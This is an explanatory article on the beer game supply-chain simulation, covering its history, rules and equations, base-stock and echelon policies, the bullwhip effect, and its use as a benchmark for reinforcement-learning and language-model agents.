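# The Beer Game as a Test of Learned Multi-Agent Supply-Chain Policies

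## What is the beer game, and what happens in a week of play?

The beer game is a simulation of a supply chain in which four players (a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory) send orders for beer up the chain and cases of beer down it. Each player's only decision each week is how much to order, and the team tries to minimize its total cost. Management schools have used the game for decades to show how a decision that looks sensible in one part of a system can cause problems in another. Researchers who build learning programs took it up later because it is a small problem that takes little computing power to simulate, and its players must cooperate without talking to each other.

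### Where the game came from

*History of the Beer Game* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) traces the game to 1956 and 1957, when people at General Electric described a puzzle to Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their household-appliance factory in Kentucky would run three shifts, seven days a week, and then lay off half its workers two or three years later. They blamed the business cycle but were not fully convinced. Forrester simulated the factory by hand in a notebook, with columns for employees, production, backlog and inventory and a line for each week. He calculated each week's production from the figures on the previous line. The swings appeared even when market demand stayed constant, so the business cycle could not fully explain them. Such exercises grew into a field that Forrester called industrial dynamics, and later system dynamics, which studies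 how stocks, flows and delays produce a system's behavior.

The classroom game developed gradually from a three-stage version that Forrester's group used as a class exercise in MIT's 1958 summer session. By 1961 Willard Fey, a member of the group, had designed a table layout for four players, with blue cards for orders and orange cards for shipments. The aim then was to hold stock at 6,000 units while customer demand fell from 1,200 to 1,000. The game gained costs in 1969 and a beer theme in 1973. The name "Beer Distribution Game" dates from 1984, when John Sterman of MIT wrote a formal protocol for running it. The penalty for an unfilled order, previously 2 dollars a week, settled at 1 dollar at about that time. The game is still widely used, and MIT Sloan's *Teaching Resources Library* offers an online version for groups of four to more than four hundred people.

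### Four players who may not talk

Customers buy beer from the retailer, who buys from the wholesaler, who buys from the distributor, who buys from the factory. The factory brews what it needs, with no capacity limit. Each of these four positions is called a stage. "Downstream" means towards the customer, and "upstream" means towards the factory.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes sessions in which every player put a dollar into a kitty and the team with the lowest total cost took all of it. A player therefore gained nothing by saving money at a teammate's expense. The game leader forbade players to communicate within or between teams, so only orders and beer passed between stages. Each week the retailer turned over the top card of a deck, read the customer demand, and discarded the card face down without anyone else seeing it. The wholesaler knew only what the retailer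 had ordered, and learned it late. The distributor knew only what the wholesaler had ordered, and so on up to the factory.

Players know their own stock, their backlog (orders received but not yet filled) and everything they have ordered so far. Around a real table, they also learn things the rules never meant them to know. Sterman concedes that players could see how high the other piles on the board were, and that their outbursts gave away information too. Software removes this extra information. In the simulator that Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, a stage observes its stock or backlog, the quantity it has on order, the order that has just come in and the shipment that has just arrived. If a delivery is short, the stage cannot tell from those numbers whether its supplier ran out or its supplier's supplier did.

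### One week, in order

On the standard board a week runs like this for every stage.

1. Goods arrive. The stage takes in the cases that its supplier shipped two weeks earlier, and the shipment behind them moves one place closer.
2. An order arrives. The retailer turns over a customer card; the others read the slip that their own customer wrote two weeks earlier.
3. The stage ships. It owes the new order plus any backlog, and it sends as much of that total as its stock allows. The rest stays in the backlog. Unfilled orders never lapse.
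4. The stage records its stock or backlog and pays for it.
5. The stage writes a new order to its supplier. The factory writes a production request to itself.

If the retailer writes an order at the end of week 5, the wholesaler reads it in week 7 and ships the beer that week if it has enough. The beer reaches the retailer at the start of week 9. The lead time is therefore four weeks, made up of a two-week information delay and a two-week shipping delay. Sterman's paper gives the lag as three weeks in one passage and four in others. Both counts make sense because three full weeks lie between the end of week 5 and the start of week 9. The factory's lead time is one week shorter, at three weeks, because its production request takes one week to process and the beer takes two weeks to brew.

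Not every version follows this sequence. Martinez-Moyano records that in Edwin Jarmain's 1963 version, players filled orders before receiving the week's delivery. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues have each stage choose its order before that week's goods change hands. Either sequence works, but changing it can make the information a player has when ordering a week older or newer, which matters in a game about delays.

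### The same week in equations

Number the stages $i = 1$ (retailer) to $i = 4$ (factory). For stage $i$ in week $t$, let $R_i(t)$ be the goods that arrive, $D_i(t)$ the order that arrives, $S_i(t)$ the quantity shipped downstream and $O_i(t)$ the order the stage places. Let $H_i(t)$ be its stock on hand at the end of the week and $B_i(t)$ its backlog. The delays link neighbouring stages. $D_1(t)$ is simply customer demand, and otherwise

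$$D_i(t) = O_{i-1}(t-2) \quad \text{for } i = 2, 3, 4,$$

$$R_i(t) = S_{i+1}(t-2) \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3, \qquad R_4(t) = O_4(t-3).$$

A stage ships the smaller of what it has and what it owes:

$$S_i(t) = \min\{\,H_i(t-1) + R_i(t),\; B_i(t-1) + D_i(t)\,\}.$$

Stock and backlog follow from that:

$$H_i(t) = H_i(t-1) + R_i(t) - S_i(t), \qquad B_i(t) = B_i(t-1) + D_i(t) - S_i(t).$$

The inventory level is stock minus backlog, $I_i(t) = H_i(t) - B_i(t)$, so a negative number means unfilled orders. Subtract the second equation from the first and the shipment drops out:

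$$I_i(t) = I_i(t-1) + R_i(t) - D_i(t).$$

The supply line is everything a stage has ordered and not yet received, including whatever its supplier owes it:

$$SL_i(t) = SL_i(t-1) + O_i(t) - R_i(t).$$

Inventory level plus supply line gives the inventory position. Arrivals cancel out of it, because they only move beer from one term to the other, and it changes only when a stage orders more or less than its customer ordered from it. The team's total cost over $T$ weeks is

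$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bigl( h\,H_i(t) + b\,B_i(t) \bigr),$$

where $h$ is the weekly cost of holding one case and $b$ the weekly cost of owing one. The standard game has no charge for placing an order and no sales revenue.

Two published descriptions of the game get the shipment equation wrong. If a stage owes 4 cases from last week, receives 8 and gets a new order for 8, it owes 12, so it should ship 8 and still owe 4. The formula in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) and the pseudocode in *Online Supplements for A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* would both have it ship only 4. They subtract the old backlog from the arriving goods but don't send those cases to the customer who was waiting for them. The stage's own records balance, but 4 cases disappear on the way downstream. The error may not be in the code that produced the results,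 but anyone who rebuilds the game from either text will get a supply chain that loses beer whenever a stage runs short.

### The usual settings

Every stage starts with 12 cases in stock. Each shipping or production box on the board holds 4 cases, and each order slip in transit is for 4 cases. A retailer's supply line at the end of a week is therefore 16 cases, with 8 on order slips and 8 in shipping boxes, and its inventory position is 28. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week and owing one costs a dollar.

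Customers want 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 cases a week from week 5 onwards. Papers on the game call this classic demand. During the opening weeks, the leader tells every player to order 4, which keeps the chain in balance while people learn the mechanics. The increase to 8 cases is the only outside disturbance in the game. Sterman chose a single step over a more realistic pattern with seasons or noise because it makes the players' reactions easier to analyse.

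The leader tells the players that the game will last 50 weeks but stops it after about 36. Beer ordered in the last weeks arrives too late to be useful, so players who knew the true ending would stop ordering and run their stock down. The same problem arises in simulations, so Paine (2021), in *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction*, trains a program on games of random length to keep it from learning strategies specific to the final weeks.

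### What happens if everyone passes the order on

The simplest rule is to order exactly what your customer has just ordered from you, without forecasting demand or ordering extra out of panic. We assume here that all four stages follow this rule under classic demand. To keep the arithmetic the same at every stage, we also assume that the factory has the same four-week lead time as the others.

In week 5 the retailer sells 8 cases, receives 4 and orders 8. The extra beer won't arrive until week 9, so the retailer's inventory level falls by 4 cases a week, from 12 to 8 in week 5 and then to 4, 0 and −4 over the next three weeks. From week 9, if the wholesaler ships in full, the retailer receives 8 cases a week and sells 8, so its inventory level stays at −4 as long as it keeps ordering 8.

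But the wholesaler does not keep shipping in full. It first sees an order for 8 in week 7, and its inventory then follows the same path as the retailer's, two weeks later: 8, 4, 0 and, in week 10, −4. That week it owes 8 cases and has 4. The short shipment reaches the retailer in week 12 and pushes its inventory down to −8. The distributor runs short in week 12, which leaves the wholesaler 4 cases lower in week 14 and the retailer 4 lower in week 16. The factory runs short in week 14, and its 4-case shortfall passes down the chain to the retailer by week 20.

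| End of week | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | −4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | −8 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| 14 | −8 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| 16 | −12 | −8 | −8 | −4 |
| 18 | −12 | −12 | −8 | −4 |
| 20 and after | −16 | −12 | −8 | −4 |

From week 20 on, the team pays 40 dollars a week for backlogs that never shrink. The total over 36 weeks is 1,112 dollars: 398 for the retailer, 318 for the wholesaler, 238 for the distributor and 158 for the factory. On the physical board, where the factory waits only three weeks, its inventory falls to exactly zero but it never runs short. The lasting backlogs, from retailer to factory, are 12, 8, 4 and 0, and the 36-week total is 792 dollars. Over 50 weeks the total would be 1,128 dollars, well below the average of around 2,000 that MIT News reports for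 teams of people.

A stage that orders only what its customer orders never changes its inventory position, which is its inventory level plus its supply line, so the retailer's stays at 28. At 8 cases a week and a four-week lead time, the pipeline holds 32 cases instead of the earlier 16. The additional 16 come out of the retailer's stock, which was only 12. The wholesaler also ends up owing the retailer 12 cases, which brings the supply line to 44 and the inventory level to 28 − 44 = −16.

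To get back to zero, the retailer would have to make a one-time order of 4 cases more than its customers ordered. The wholesaler would have to pass on those 4 and add 4 of its own, for a one-time extra of 8. The distributor's extra would be 12 and the factory's 16. So even if all four players knew exactly what had happened and wanted only to clear their backlogs, the extra orders would grow at every stage up the chain.

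### The bullwhip effect and how to measure it

That growth has a name. The bullwhip effect is the growth of order variability from one stage to the next upstream. The usual measure divides the variance of the orders a stage places by the variance of the orders it receives:

$$\text{bullwhip ratio of stage } i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(O_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(D_i)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the stage amplifies the variation in orders, and a ratio below 1 means that it smooths it. For a whole chain, researchers compare the variance of the factory's orders with that of the retailer's orders or customer demand. In Sterman's games with human players, the variance of factory orders averaged 5.5 times that of retail orders.

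The variance ratio can mislead when demand is a single step and the record is short. In the pass-through example, no stage orders more than 8 cases, and every stage repeats its customer's orders after a delay. Over 36 weeks, the retailer orders 4 cases in 4 weeks and 8 cases in 32, a variance of 1.58, while the factory orders 4 cases in 10 weeks and 8 cases in 26, a variance of 3.21. The ratio for the chain is therefore 2.03 instead of the expected 1, solely because of where the step falls in each record. (With randomly varying demand and a long record, passing orders on does give a ratio very close to 1.) This effect does not account for the human figure, since factory orders in Sterman's games peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times the largest customer order. A modest ratio from a short game with a single step is weaker evidence of amplification.

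### The game as a problem for learning agents

In machine learning, an agent is whatever makes the decisions, here usually a program that runs one stage. Each week it receives an observation (its stock, its backlog and the order that has just come in) and takes an action, which is the size of its next order. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Ordering whatever was ordered from you is a policy, though a poor one. The reward is a number that scores each week, normally the cost with a minus sign. In week 20 of the example, the retailer's own reward would be −16 and the team's −40. One complete game is an episode. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent plays many episodes, tries different actions and adjusts its policy towards those that bring a higher total reward. The agent is never shown a correct order and learns only from the costs. Many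 of these methods count later rewards for slightly less than immediate ones.

The game suits such methods for practical reasons. A session with people takes about 90 minutes, whereas Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues could train an agent on up to 60,000 simulated games. The cost formula provides a reward without human judges, and decades of classroom play provide human results for comparison.

The game also poses an open theoretical question. If everyone plays sensibly, theory has a good answer in the base-stock policy, which orders whatever brings the inventory position back to a fixed target. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues point out that once some teammates stop playing sensibly, no one knows the best policy for the remaining player. A learning agent might find one by trial. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues,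 2026) uses the game because it turns one simple weekly decision into a problem of coordination with delayed feedback. The paper puts a language model in each of the four seats and scores the group, whereas most tests of language models score a single model on a task of its own.

Researchers still change the game's settings. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business simulations for testing language-model agents, includes a beer game with demand in the hundreds and a shorter information delay.

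| Version | Customer demand | Information + shipping delay | Length | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterman | 4 a week, then 8 from week 5 | 2 + 2 weeks | about 36 weeks | four people |
| Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues, first experiments | 0, 1 or 2 at random | 2 + 2 weeks | random | one learning agent and three co-players |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0 to 8 at random | 2 + 2 weeks | 20 weeks | four language models |
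| *EnterpriseBench* | 100 a week, then 400 from week 2 | 1 + 2 weeks | 25 weeks | one language model and three co-players |

A co-player is a stage controlled by something other than the agent under training or test, often a fixed formula. In *EnterpriseBench* the tested model always plays the retailer and formulas run the other three stages. That tests how the model copes with a jump in demand, but gives little evidence of whether several models could manage a chain together. Jiang and colleagues change the game more deeply, though less visibly, by having each of their four agents minimise its own cost rather than the team's. A wholesaler that keeps its stock low at the retailer's expense may therefore be playing well in their version, though it would be playing badly in Sterman's.

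## What is the best that four coordinated players could do?

A team that only passes orders on never replaces the stock it loses when demand rises. The base-stock policy fixes this by having every stage order enough each week to bring its inventory position (inventory level plus supply line) back up to a fixed target. Under conditions that the beer game partly meets, no other rule has a lower average cost over a long game.

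### One stage and one target

Take a single stage whose supplier never runs out, with a lead time of four weeks. At the end of week $t$ it orders enough to bring its inventory position to $y$. By week $t+4$ everything counted in $y$ has arrived, and nothing ordered later has. Its inventory level that week is therefore

$$I(t+4) = y - \bigl[D(t+1) + D(t+2) + D(t+3) + D(t+4)\bigr].$$

The stage has no influence over demand, so $y$ is its only means of controlling that week's cost. One more case in $y$ costs $h$ if the case is left over and saves $b$ if the stage would otherwise have been short. The best $y$ balances the two, which happens when

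$$P(\text{short}) = \frac{h}{h+b}.$$

At the standard costs of 50 cents and a dollar, the stage should accept being short in one week out of three. If each week's demand is drawn independently from the same distribution, the same $y$ is best every week, and that $y$ is the target.

The argument assumes that costs rise in proportion to stock and backlog, so that the expected cost has a single lowest point. It also assumes that there is no fixed charge per order and no capacity limit. With a fixed charge, a stage would do better to wait and order in batches. With a capacity limit, a stage might be unable to get back to its target after a busy week. The beer game has neither a fixed charge nor a capacity limit.

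### Why the orders do not grow

Once a stage has reached its target $S_i$, an incoming order of $D_i(t)$ lowers its inventory position to $S_i - D_i(t)$. Its next order is

$$O_i(t) = S_i - \bigl(S_i - D_i(t)\bigr) = D_i(t).$$

A stage with a fixed target orders exactly what its customer ordered. The lead time affects the size of the target but not the size of these orders, so delay alone does not force orders to swing more upstream. Amplification needs another cause, such as a stage that revises its target as its forecast changes.

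*The Stationary Beer Game* (Chen and Samroengraja, 1998) simulates a version of the game in which customer demand averages 50 kegs a week with a standard deviation of 20, and every player knows both figures. When all four stages kept to the best targets, each stage's orders were the customers' demand shifted in time, except in the first few weeks.

The base-stock policy therefore behaves almost exactly like passing each incoming order on unchanged, except that its opening order raises the inventory position to a calculated level.

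Smooth orders alone are not enough. A stage that ordered 50 kegs every week would have no variation in its orders, but Chen and Samroengraja call this a terrible strategy in the long run. After a run of high or low demand, its orders would not correct its stock. After 30 weeks, the accumulated error in stock would have a standard deviation of about 110 kegs.

### How Clark and Scarf split the chain

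When a wholesaler runs low on stock, the retailer waits longer for deliveries, so the best stock target for one stage seems to depend on the targets of all the others. Clark and Scarf (1960) solved this problem in *Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem*. Andrew Clark had worked on stocks for the US Air Force, where poor support from the central depot was holding back supply at the bases. He had devised a way to set stock levels one facility at a time but could not prove that it was optimal. Herbert Scarf worked out the proof in April 1959, as Clark (2004) recalls in *Comments on "Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem"*.

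The method tracks each stage's echelon stock, which is everything on its own shelves, plus everything in transit to or held by the stages downstream, minus what the retailer owes its customers. At the start of the standard beer game, the retailer's echelon stock is 12 cases. The wholesaler's is 32, which includes its own 12, the 8 on their way to the retailer and the retailer's 12. The distributor's is 52 and the factory's is 72.

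This way of counting makes the costs separable. van Houtum (2006), in *Multiechelon Production/Inventory Systems*, sets out the algebra for two stages, and it extends to four. In Chen and Samroengraja's game, holding a keg for a week costs 1 dollar at the retailer, 75 cents at the wholesaler, 50 at the distributor and 25 at the factory. Only the retailer pays for backlog, at 10 dollars a keg. If $X_i$ is the echelon stock of stage $i$ and $B_1$ the retailer's backlog, the weekly cost is

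$$0.25\,(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4) + 11\,B_1.$$

A keg at the retailer counts in all four echelon stocks and so costs a dollar, while a keg at the factory counts in one and costs 25 cents. (The formula also charges for beer in transit, which the game does not. But demand and the shipping delay fix the average amount in transit, so the charge has no effect on which policy is best.)

Now the problem can be solved from the customer upwards.

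1. Find the retailer's best target as though the wholesaler never ran out.
2. Work out how much the retailer's expected cost rises whenever the wholesaler has too little to bring it up to that target. Clark and Scarf treat this as a penalty that the wholesaler's shortage induces.
3. Find the wholesaler's best target, counting its own share of the holding cost plus the induced penalty.
4. Repeat for the distributor and the factory.

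Each of the four targets can now be found separately, starting with the retailer's. Raising the retailer's target by one keg adds only 25 cents a week in holding costs, because the keg would otherwise sit at the wholesaler for 75 cents. It saves 11 dollars in any week when the retailer would have been short. The retailer should therefore be short with probability 0.25/11, or 2.3 per cent. If demand is normally distributed, this puts the target two standard deviations above average demand. Four weeks' demand averages 200 kegs with a standard deviation of 40, so the target is 200 + 2 × 40 = 280 kegs. Chen and Samroengraja give the same figure.

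That cost formula can be split by stage only if the retailer alone pays for backlog. The wholesaler's backlog depends on both the retailer's orders and the wholesaler's own stock, so charging for it would tie two stages' decisions together in one term.

Beer-game players also cannot see echelon stock, since it includes stock held by other players, but they don't need to. Chen and Samroengraja report that a fixed target for each stage's own inventory position is optimal in their game, even with the information delays, and every player has the numbers to follow one. Optimal play still costs 125 dollars a week in the long run, which would fall to 51 dollars if orders reached suppliers immediately.

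### What is inside a target

A target is the average demand over the lead time plus safety stock to cover above-average demand. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues use four sets of targets as benchmarks for their learning agent. The table splits these and Chen and Samroengraja's original set into the two parts, and each cell lists values from retailer to factory.

| Weekly demand | Targets | Average lead-time demand | Safety stock |
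|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 32, 32, 32, 24 | 32, 32, 32, 24 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Normal, mean 10, s.d. 2 | 48, 43, 41, 30 | 40, 40, 40, 30 | 8, 3, 1, 0 |
| Normal, mean 50, s.d. 20 | 280, 225, 214, 153 | 200, 200, 200, 150 | 80, 25, 14, 3 |
| 0 to 8 at random | 19, 20, 20, 14 | 16, 16, 16, 12 | 3, 4, 4, 2 |
| 0, 1 or 2 at random | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, −4, −4 |

The first row is the benchmark for classic demand. It has no safety stock because demand of exactly 8 a week is fully predictable. The factory's target is lower than the other stages' because its lead time is shorter, at three weeks. On the standard board, the factory starts at its target inventory position of 24, while the other three stages each start at 28, 4 cases below target.

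If all four players adopt these targets in week 1, the retailer, wholesaler and distributor each add 4 cases to their first order, and from then on everyone repeats their customer's orders. No stage runs short. All four inventory levels reach zero by week 13 and stay there, and the 36-week total cost is 180 dollars, compared with 792 dollars for passing orders on. If the players instead order 4 cases a week until week 4, as the game leader asks, and adopt the targets in week 5, they have ten one-week shortages of 4 cases and pay 204 dollars.

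Both totals are slightly above the minimum. A factory that knew when demand would rise could save 18 of the 180 dollars by brewing 4 fewer cases in week 1 and 4 more in week 10. Both totals are also unfair standards for players who have not been told that demand will settle at 8, because the target of 32 depends on knowing this.

When demand is normally distributed, most of the safety stock sits at the retailer. The factory in the second row has none, so it will be short about half the time. These shortages are part of the best plan because a backlog at the factory costs nothing in itself and matters only if the shortage reaches the customer.

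In the last row, holding a case costs 2 at every stage, and only the retailer pays for backlog, also at 2. Beer costs as much to keep upstream as at the retailer, where it is more useful. The retailer's target is 8, the most that customers can buy in four weeks, so a higher target would not help. The four targets add up to 16, the average demand over the chain's total lead time of sixteen weeks. This fits the rule for a single stage, since with equal holding and backlog costs the chain should be short half the time. The distributor and the factory have targets of zero, so they keep no stock and order only what others have already ordered from them.

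Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues report an average cost of 2.07 a period for this policy, of which the retailer pays 2.01, the wholesaler 0.06, the distributor 0.03 and the factory nothing. The split makes sense, but the total looks too low for the delays the paper states. With these targets, the retailer's inventory level is nearly always 16 minus total demand over the previous 16 weeks. This level is on average about 2.6 cases away from zero, which would cost the retailer about 5.2 a period. The reported figure is safer to use as a benchmark for other policies run in the same simulator than as the true minimum cost for the game.

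Chen and Samroengraja's best policy costs 125 dollars a week in the long run but 196 a week over the first 30 weeks, because of the starting stocks. One of 55 student teams managed 182, which is consistent with the theorem because it concerns only the long-run average.

### Where the theory stops

The standard beer game breaks one of Clark and Scarf's conditions because all four stages pay a dollar for each case they owe. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues know of no algorithm that finds the best targets under that cost rule, so they approximate them when demand is random between 0 and 8 and every stage pays for backlog. An agent that came within a few per cent of that benchmark would be close to a good policy, but not necessarily to the best one. Their paper is not entirely consistent about how much remains unknown. One passage says a base-stock policy is optimal at each stage under the game's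 conditions, while another says that even the form of the best policy is unknown for more general chains. Chen and Samroengraja say the original game has no theoretical benchmark, which is one of their reasons for designing a new game.

Classic demand breaks another condition because it changes in week 5. Fixed targets of 32 suit the 8 cases a week that customers order after the change, but are too high for the 4 a week they order before it. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues use these targets anyway, and point out that the benchmark's average cost approaches zero as the game gets longer.

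For learning agents, the most important limit is that the right target depends on how the other players behave. A target of 32 is right for a stage whose supplier usually delivers in four weeks and whose customer passes on real demand. If the supplier is often out of stock, deliveries take longer and the target is too low. If the customer over-orders in a panic and then stops, incoming orders are no longer independent from week to week, and a single fixed target may be the wrong kind of rule. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a learning program built on a neural network, to look for a better response to such teammates.

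### When each firm minimises its own cost

All of this assumes that the players want the lowest total cost, but independent firms generally want to minimise their own. *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain* (Cachon and Zipkin, 1999) studies a supplier and a retailer who each choose a base-stock target to do this. The supplier may bear part of the penalty when customers have to wait. There is nearly always exactly one Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of targets where neither firm can lower its own cost by changing only its own target. This pair differs from the one that minimises total cost, so the chain pays more than it has to even though both firms act rationally and use the right kind of policy.

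A supplier pays the full cost of the stock it holds, but some of the benefit goes to the retailer. In the extreme case, an upstream stage pays to hold stock but pays nothing for backlog. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues note that a well-trained agent minimising its own cost in that position would never order anything, and the retailer would eventually run out of beer.

Different accounting can fix this. Chen and Samroengraja propose charging each stage as though its supplier never ran out, so that no one pays for a shortage that started further up the chain. They set the charges so that players who minimize their own costs choose the targets that are best for the team. The retailer pays $0.25 for each keg it holds and $10.70 for each keg it owes. Under the single-stage rule, it should then be short 2.3 per cent of the time, which again gives a target of 280.

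## Why do delays and forecasts make orders swing more upstream?

Fixed targets keep order swings from growing upstream, but a player can set one only if demand is steady and the player knows its average. Players in Sterman's game don't know whether demand is steady or what its average is, so they must infer changes in demand from incoming orders and revise their targets as they learn. Each revision changes the player's next order, and the supplier cannot tell that change from a change in real demand. Orders can therefore swing more at each stage upstream even when all four players reason well.

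### Four causes of amplification

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, start from four conditions under which a fixed target is best and orders vary exactly as much as demand. The conditions are that the buyer has no reason to forecast from past demand, the supplier never runs short, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price stays the same. If any of these fails, a buyer who minimises its own cost can place orders that vary more than its sales.

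Demand-signal processing is the use of past demand to update a forecast. In Lee and colleagues' model, a fraction $\rho$ of each week's demand carries over into the next, so a busy week predicts more busy weeks and the buyer is right to raise its target. Orders vary more than demand even though the buyer knows exactly how demand behaves and makes no mistakes. If $\rho$ is 0.5, orders have 1.75 times the variance of demand when goods arrive before the next week's customers, and 2.82 times with the beer game's four-week lead time.

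Firms batch orders because fixed charges make it cheaper to order every few weeks. Suppose two retailers each sell about 10 cases a week, with a variance of 1, and both order in the same week, every other week. Their supplier receives orders for about 40 cases one week and none the next. Lee and colleagues' formula gives these orders a variance of 402, against 2 for customer demand. Ma and Huo (2025), in *A Critical Note on "Information Distortion in a Supply Chain"*, object that the variance of orders in real supply chains is usually less than ten times the variance of demand, and argue that batching need not amplify variance at all. But they compare only the weeks in which orders arrive, and a supplier that works every week cannot ignore the weeks without orders. Even by their own formula, a two-week order has twice the variance of weekly demand when demand in each week is independent.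 Batching smooths orders only if busy and quiet weeks tend to cancel out within an ordering cycle.

Rationing matters when several buyers share a supplier that cannot fill every order. If the supplier divides its goods in proportion to orders, a buyer who asks for more gets more, so every buyer inflates its order. General Motors avoided this by allocating scarce products according to dealers' past sales.

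When prices change, the buyer has two stock targets, one for low prices and one for high. In Lee and colleagues' example, a retailer stocks up to 100 units when the price is low, then orders nothing at the high price until its stock falls below 30.

The standard beer game rules out the last three causes. Croson and Donohue (2003) point out in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* that orders carry no fixed charge, prices never change, no stage has competing customers, and the factory has unlimited capacity. A nervous retailer may still order extra when the wholesaler runs out, but this doesn't win it a larger share of the wholesaler's stock. Only demand-signal processing remains, because Sterman's players do not know what customers will buy.

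*The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) adds a cause that the game does allow. When delivery times vary, a buyer who keeps re-estimating them also keeps changing its target. Deliveries in the beer game take longer whenever a supplier runs short, so a player could reasonably keep re-estimating delivery times too.

### How much a moving average adds

In Lee and colleagues' model, the buyer knows how demand behaves. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi, 2000) models a buyer who has to estimate it. Their book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, gives the full derivation.

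Take a stage that orders at the end of each week. It averages the last $p$ weeks of demand, multiplies by the lead time $L$, and uses the result as its target:

$$S(t) = \frac{L}{p}\bigl[D(t) + D(t-1) + \dots + D(t-p+1)\bigr].$$

Each week the average gains the newest figure and drops the oldest. The stage orders what its customer has just taken, plus the change in its target:

$$O(t) = D(t) + \frac{L}{p}\bigl[D(t) - D(t-p)\bigr] = \Bigl(1 + \frac{L}{p}\Bigr)D(t) - \frac{L}{p}\,D(t-p).$$

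If demand is independent from week to week, the variances of the two terms add up:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(O)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \Bigl(1+\frac{L}{p}\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(\frac{L}{p}\Bigr)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

With $L = 4$ and $p = 10$, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. If customers buy one extra case in a single week, the stage orders 1.4 extra cases that week. Ten weeks later, when the busy week drops out of the average, it orders 0.4 cases fewer than usual. Since mean demand is constant here, the stage is reacting to noise.

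The formula is exact for this rule, but it becomes a lower bound if the stage also re-estimates its safety stock every week, because those revisions add more variance. For normally distributed demand, Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* raises the bound by $z^2L/p^2$, where $z$ is the safety stock in standard deviations of lead-time demand. At the beer game's costs, $z$ is about 0.43, so the bound rises only from 2.12 to 2.13.

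Papers differ on what $L$ means. In the chapter by Chen and colleagues, an order written at the end of week $t$ arrives at the start of week $t+L$, which makes the beer game's $L$ 4. Simchi-Levi's lecture defines $L$ as the lead time plus one, which also gives 4 if the lead time is counted as three full weeks. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, an open-source supply-chain simulator, writes $L+1$ where Chen and colleagues write $L$, so putting 4 into that version would give 2.5. The same difference in definitions explains why Lee and colleagues find amplification at a lead time of zero and Michna does not. Lee and colleagues' zero corresponds to $L = 1$ here, because the stage still has to cover one week of demand.

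The algebra also allows negative orders, which means a stage can return beer free of charge. Chen and colleagues report that this made little difference in their simulations. *The impact of forecasting on the bullwhip effect*, a Lancaster University working paper, also confirms the main findings in simulations that rule out negative orders.

### From one stage to four

The table gives the variance of each stage's orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand when all four stages use this rule, each with a four-week lead time and a ten-week average. We calculated the exact values by applying the order equation four times in a row.

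| Orders placed by | Sees only incoming orders: lower bound | Sees only incoming orders: exact | Sees customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 5.12 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 13.5 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 37.7 | 9.32 |

Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound, which multiplies the single-stage ratios together to give 2.12 to the fourth power, or about 20. The exact figure is nearly twice as high because the retailer's orders, unlike customer demand, are not independent. A high order tends to be followed by a lower one ten weeks later, just as the high one drops out of the wholesaler's average, and both changes cut the wholesaler's order that week.

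If the factory has its usual three-week lead time, its bound falls to 17.0 and its exact ratio to 30.4.

These upstream figures depend heavily on free returns. With the customer demand in Chen and Samroengraja's game, a factory following the exact rule would place negative orders (returns) in about a third of all weeks. Real orders cannot be negative, so the factory's ratio of 37.7 does not predict the ratio in an actual game.

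When every stage sees customer demand, they all use the same average. Each stage passes on the order it receives plus the change in its own target, which is 0.4 times $D(t) - D(t-10)$. By the factory, these changes total 1.6 times that difference. We therefore get the factory's ratio by adding the lead times rather than multiplying the stages' ratios, and putting $L = 16$ into the formula gives 9.32.

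This calculation assumes that each order and the forecast behind it reach the next stage together, as they would in the beer game if the retailer's sales figures travelled up the chain on the order slips, taking two weeks per stage. If every stage saw the sales figures immediately, each would respond to a busy week while the retailer's order was still on its way up. The target changes reaching the factory in any one week would then come from different weeks of demand, and the factory's ratio would be only 3.08. Sharing sales figures immediately therefore reduces the swings much more than sharing them late, even with the same forecasting rule.

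### What delays do, and what forecasts do

The single-stage formula depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $p$. Doubling the lead time to eight weeks raises the variance ratio from 2.12 to 3.88, and also doubling the averaging window to 20 weeks brings it back to 2.12. With a fixed target, the variance ratio is 1 however long the delay. Delay therefore increases order variance by multiplying changes in the forecast, since the target has to cover $L$ weeks of forecast demand.

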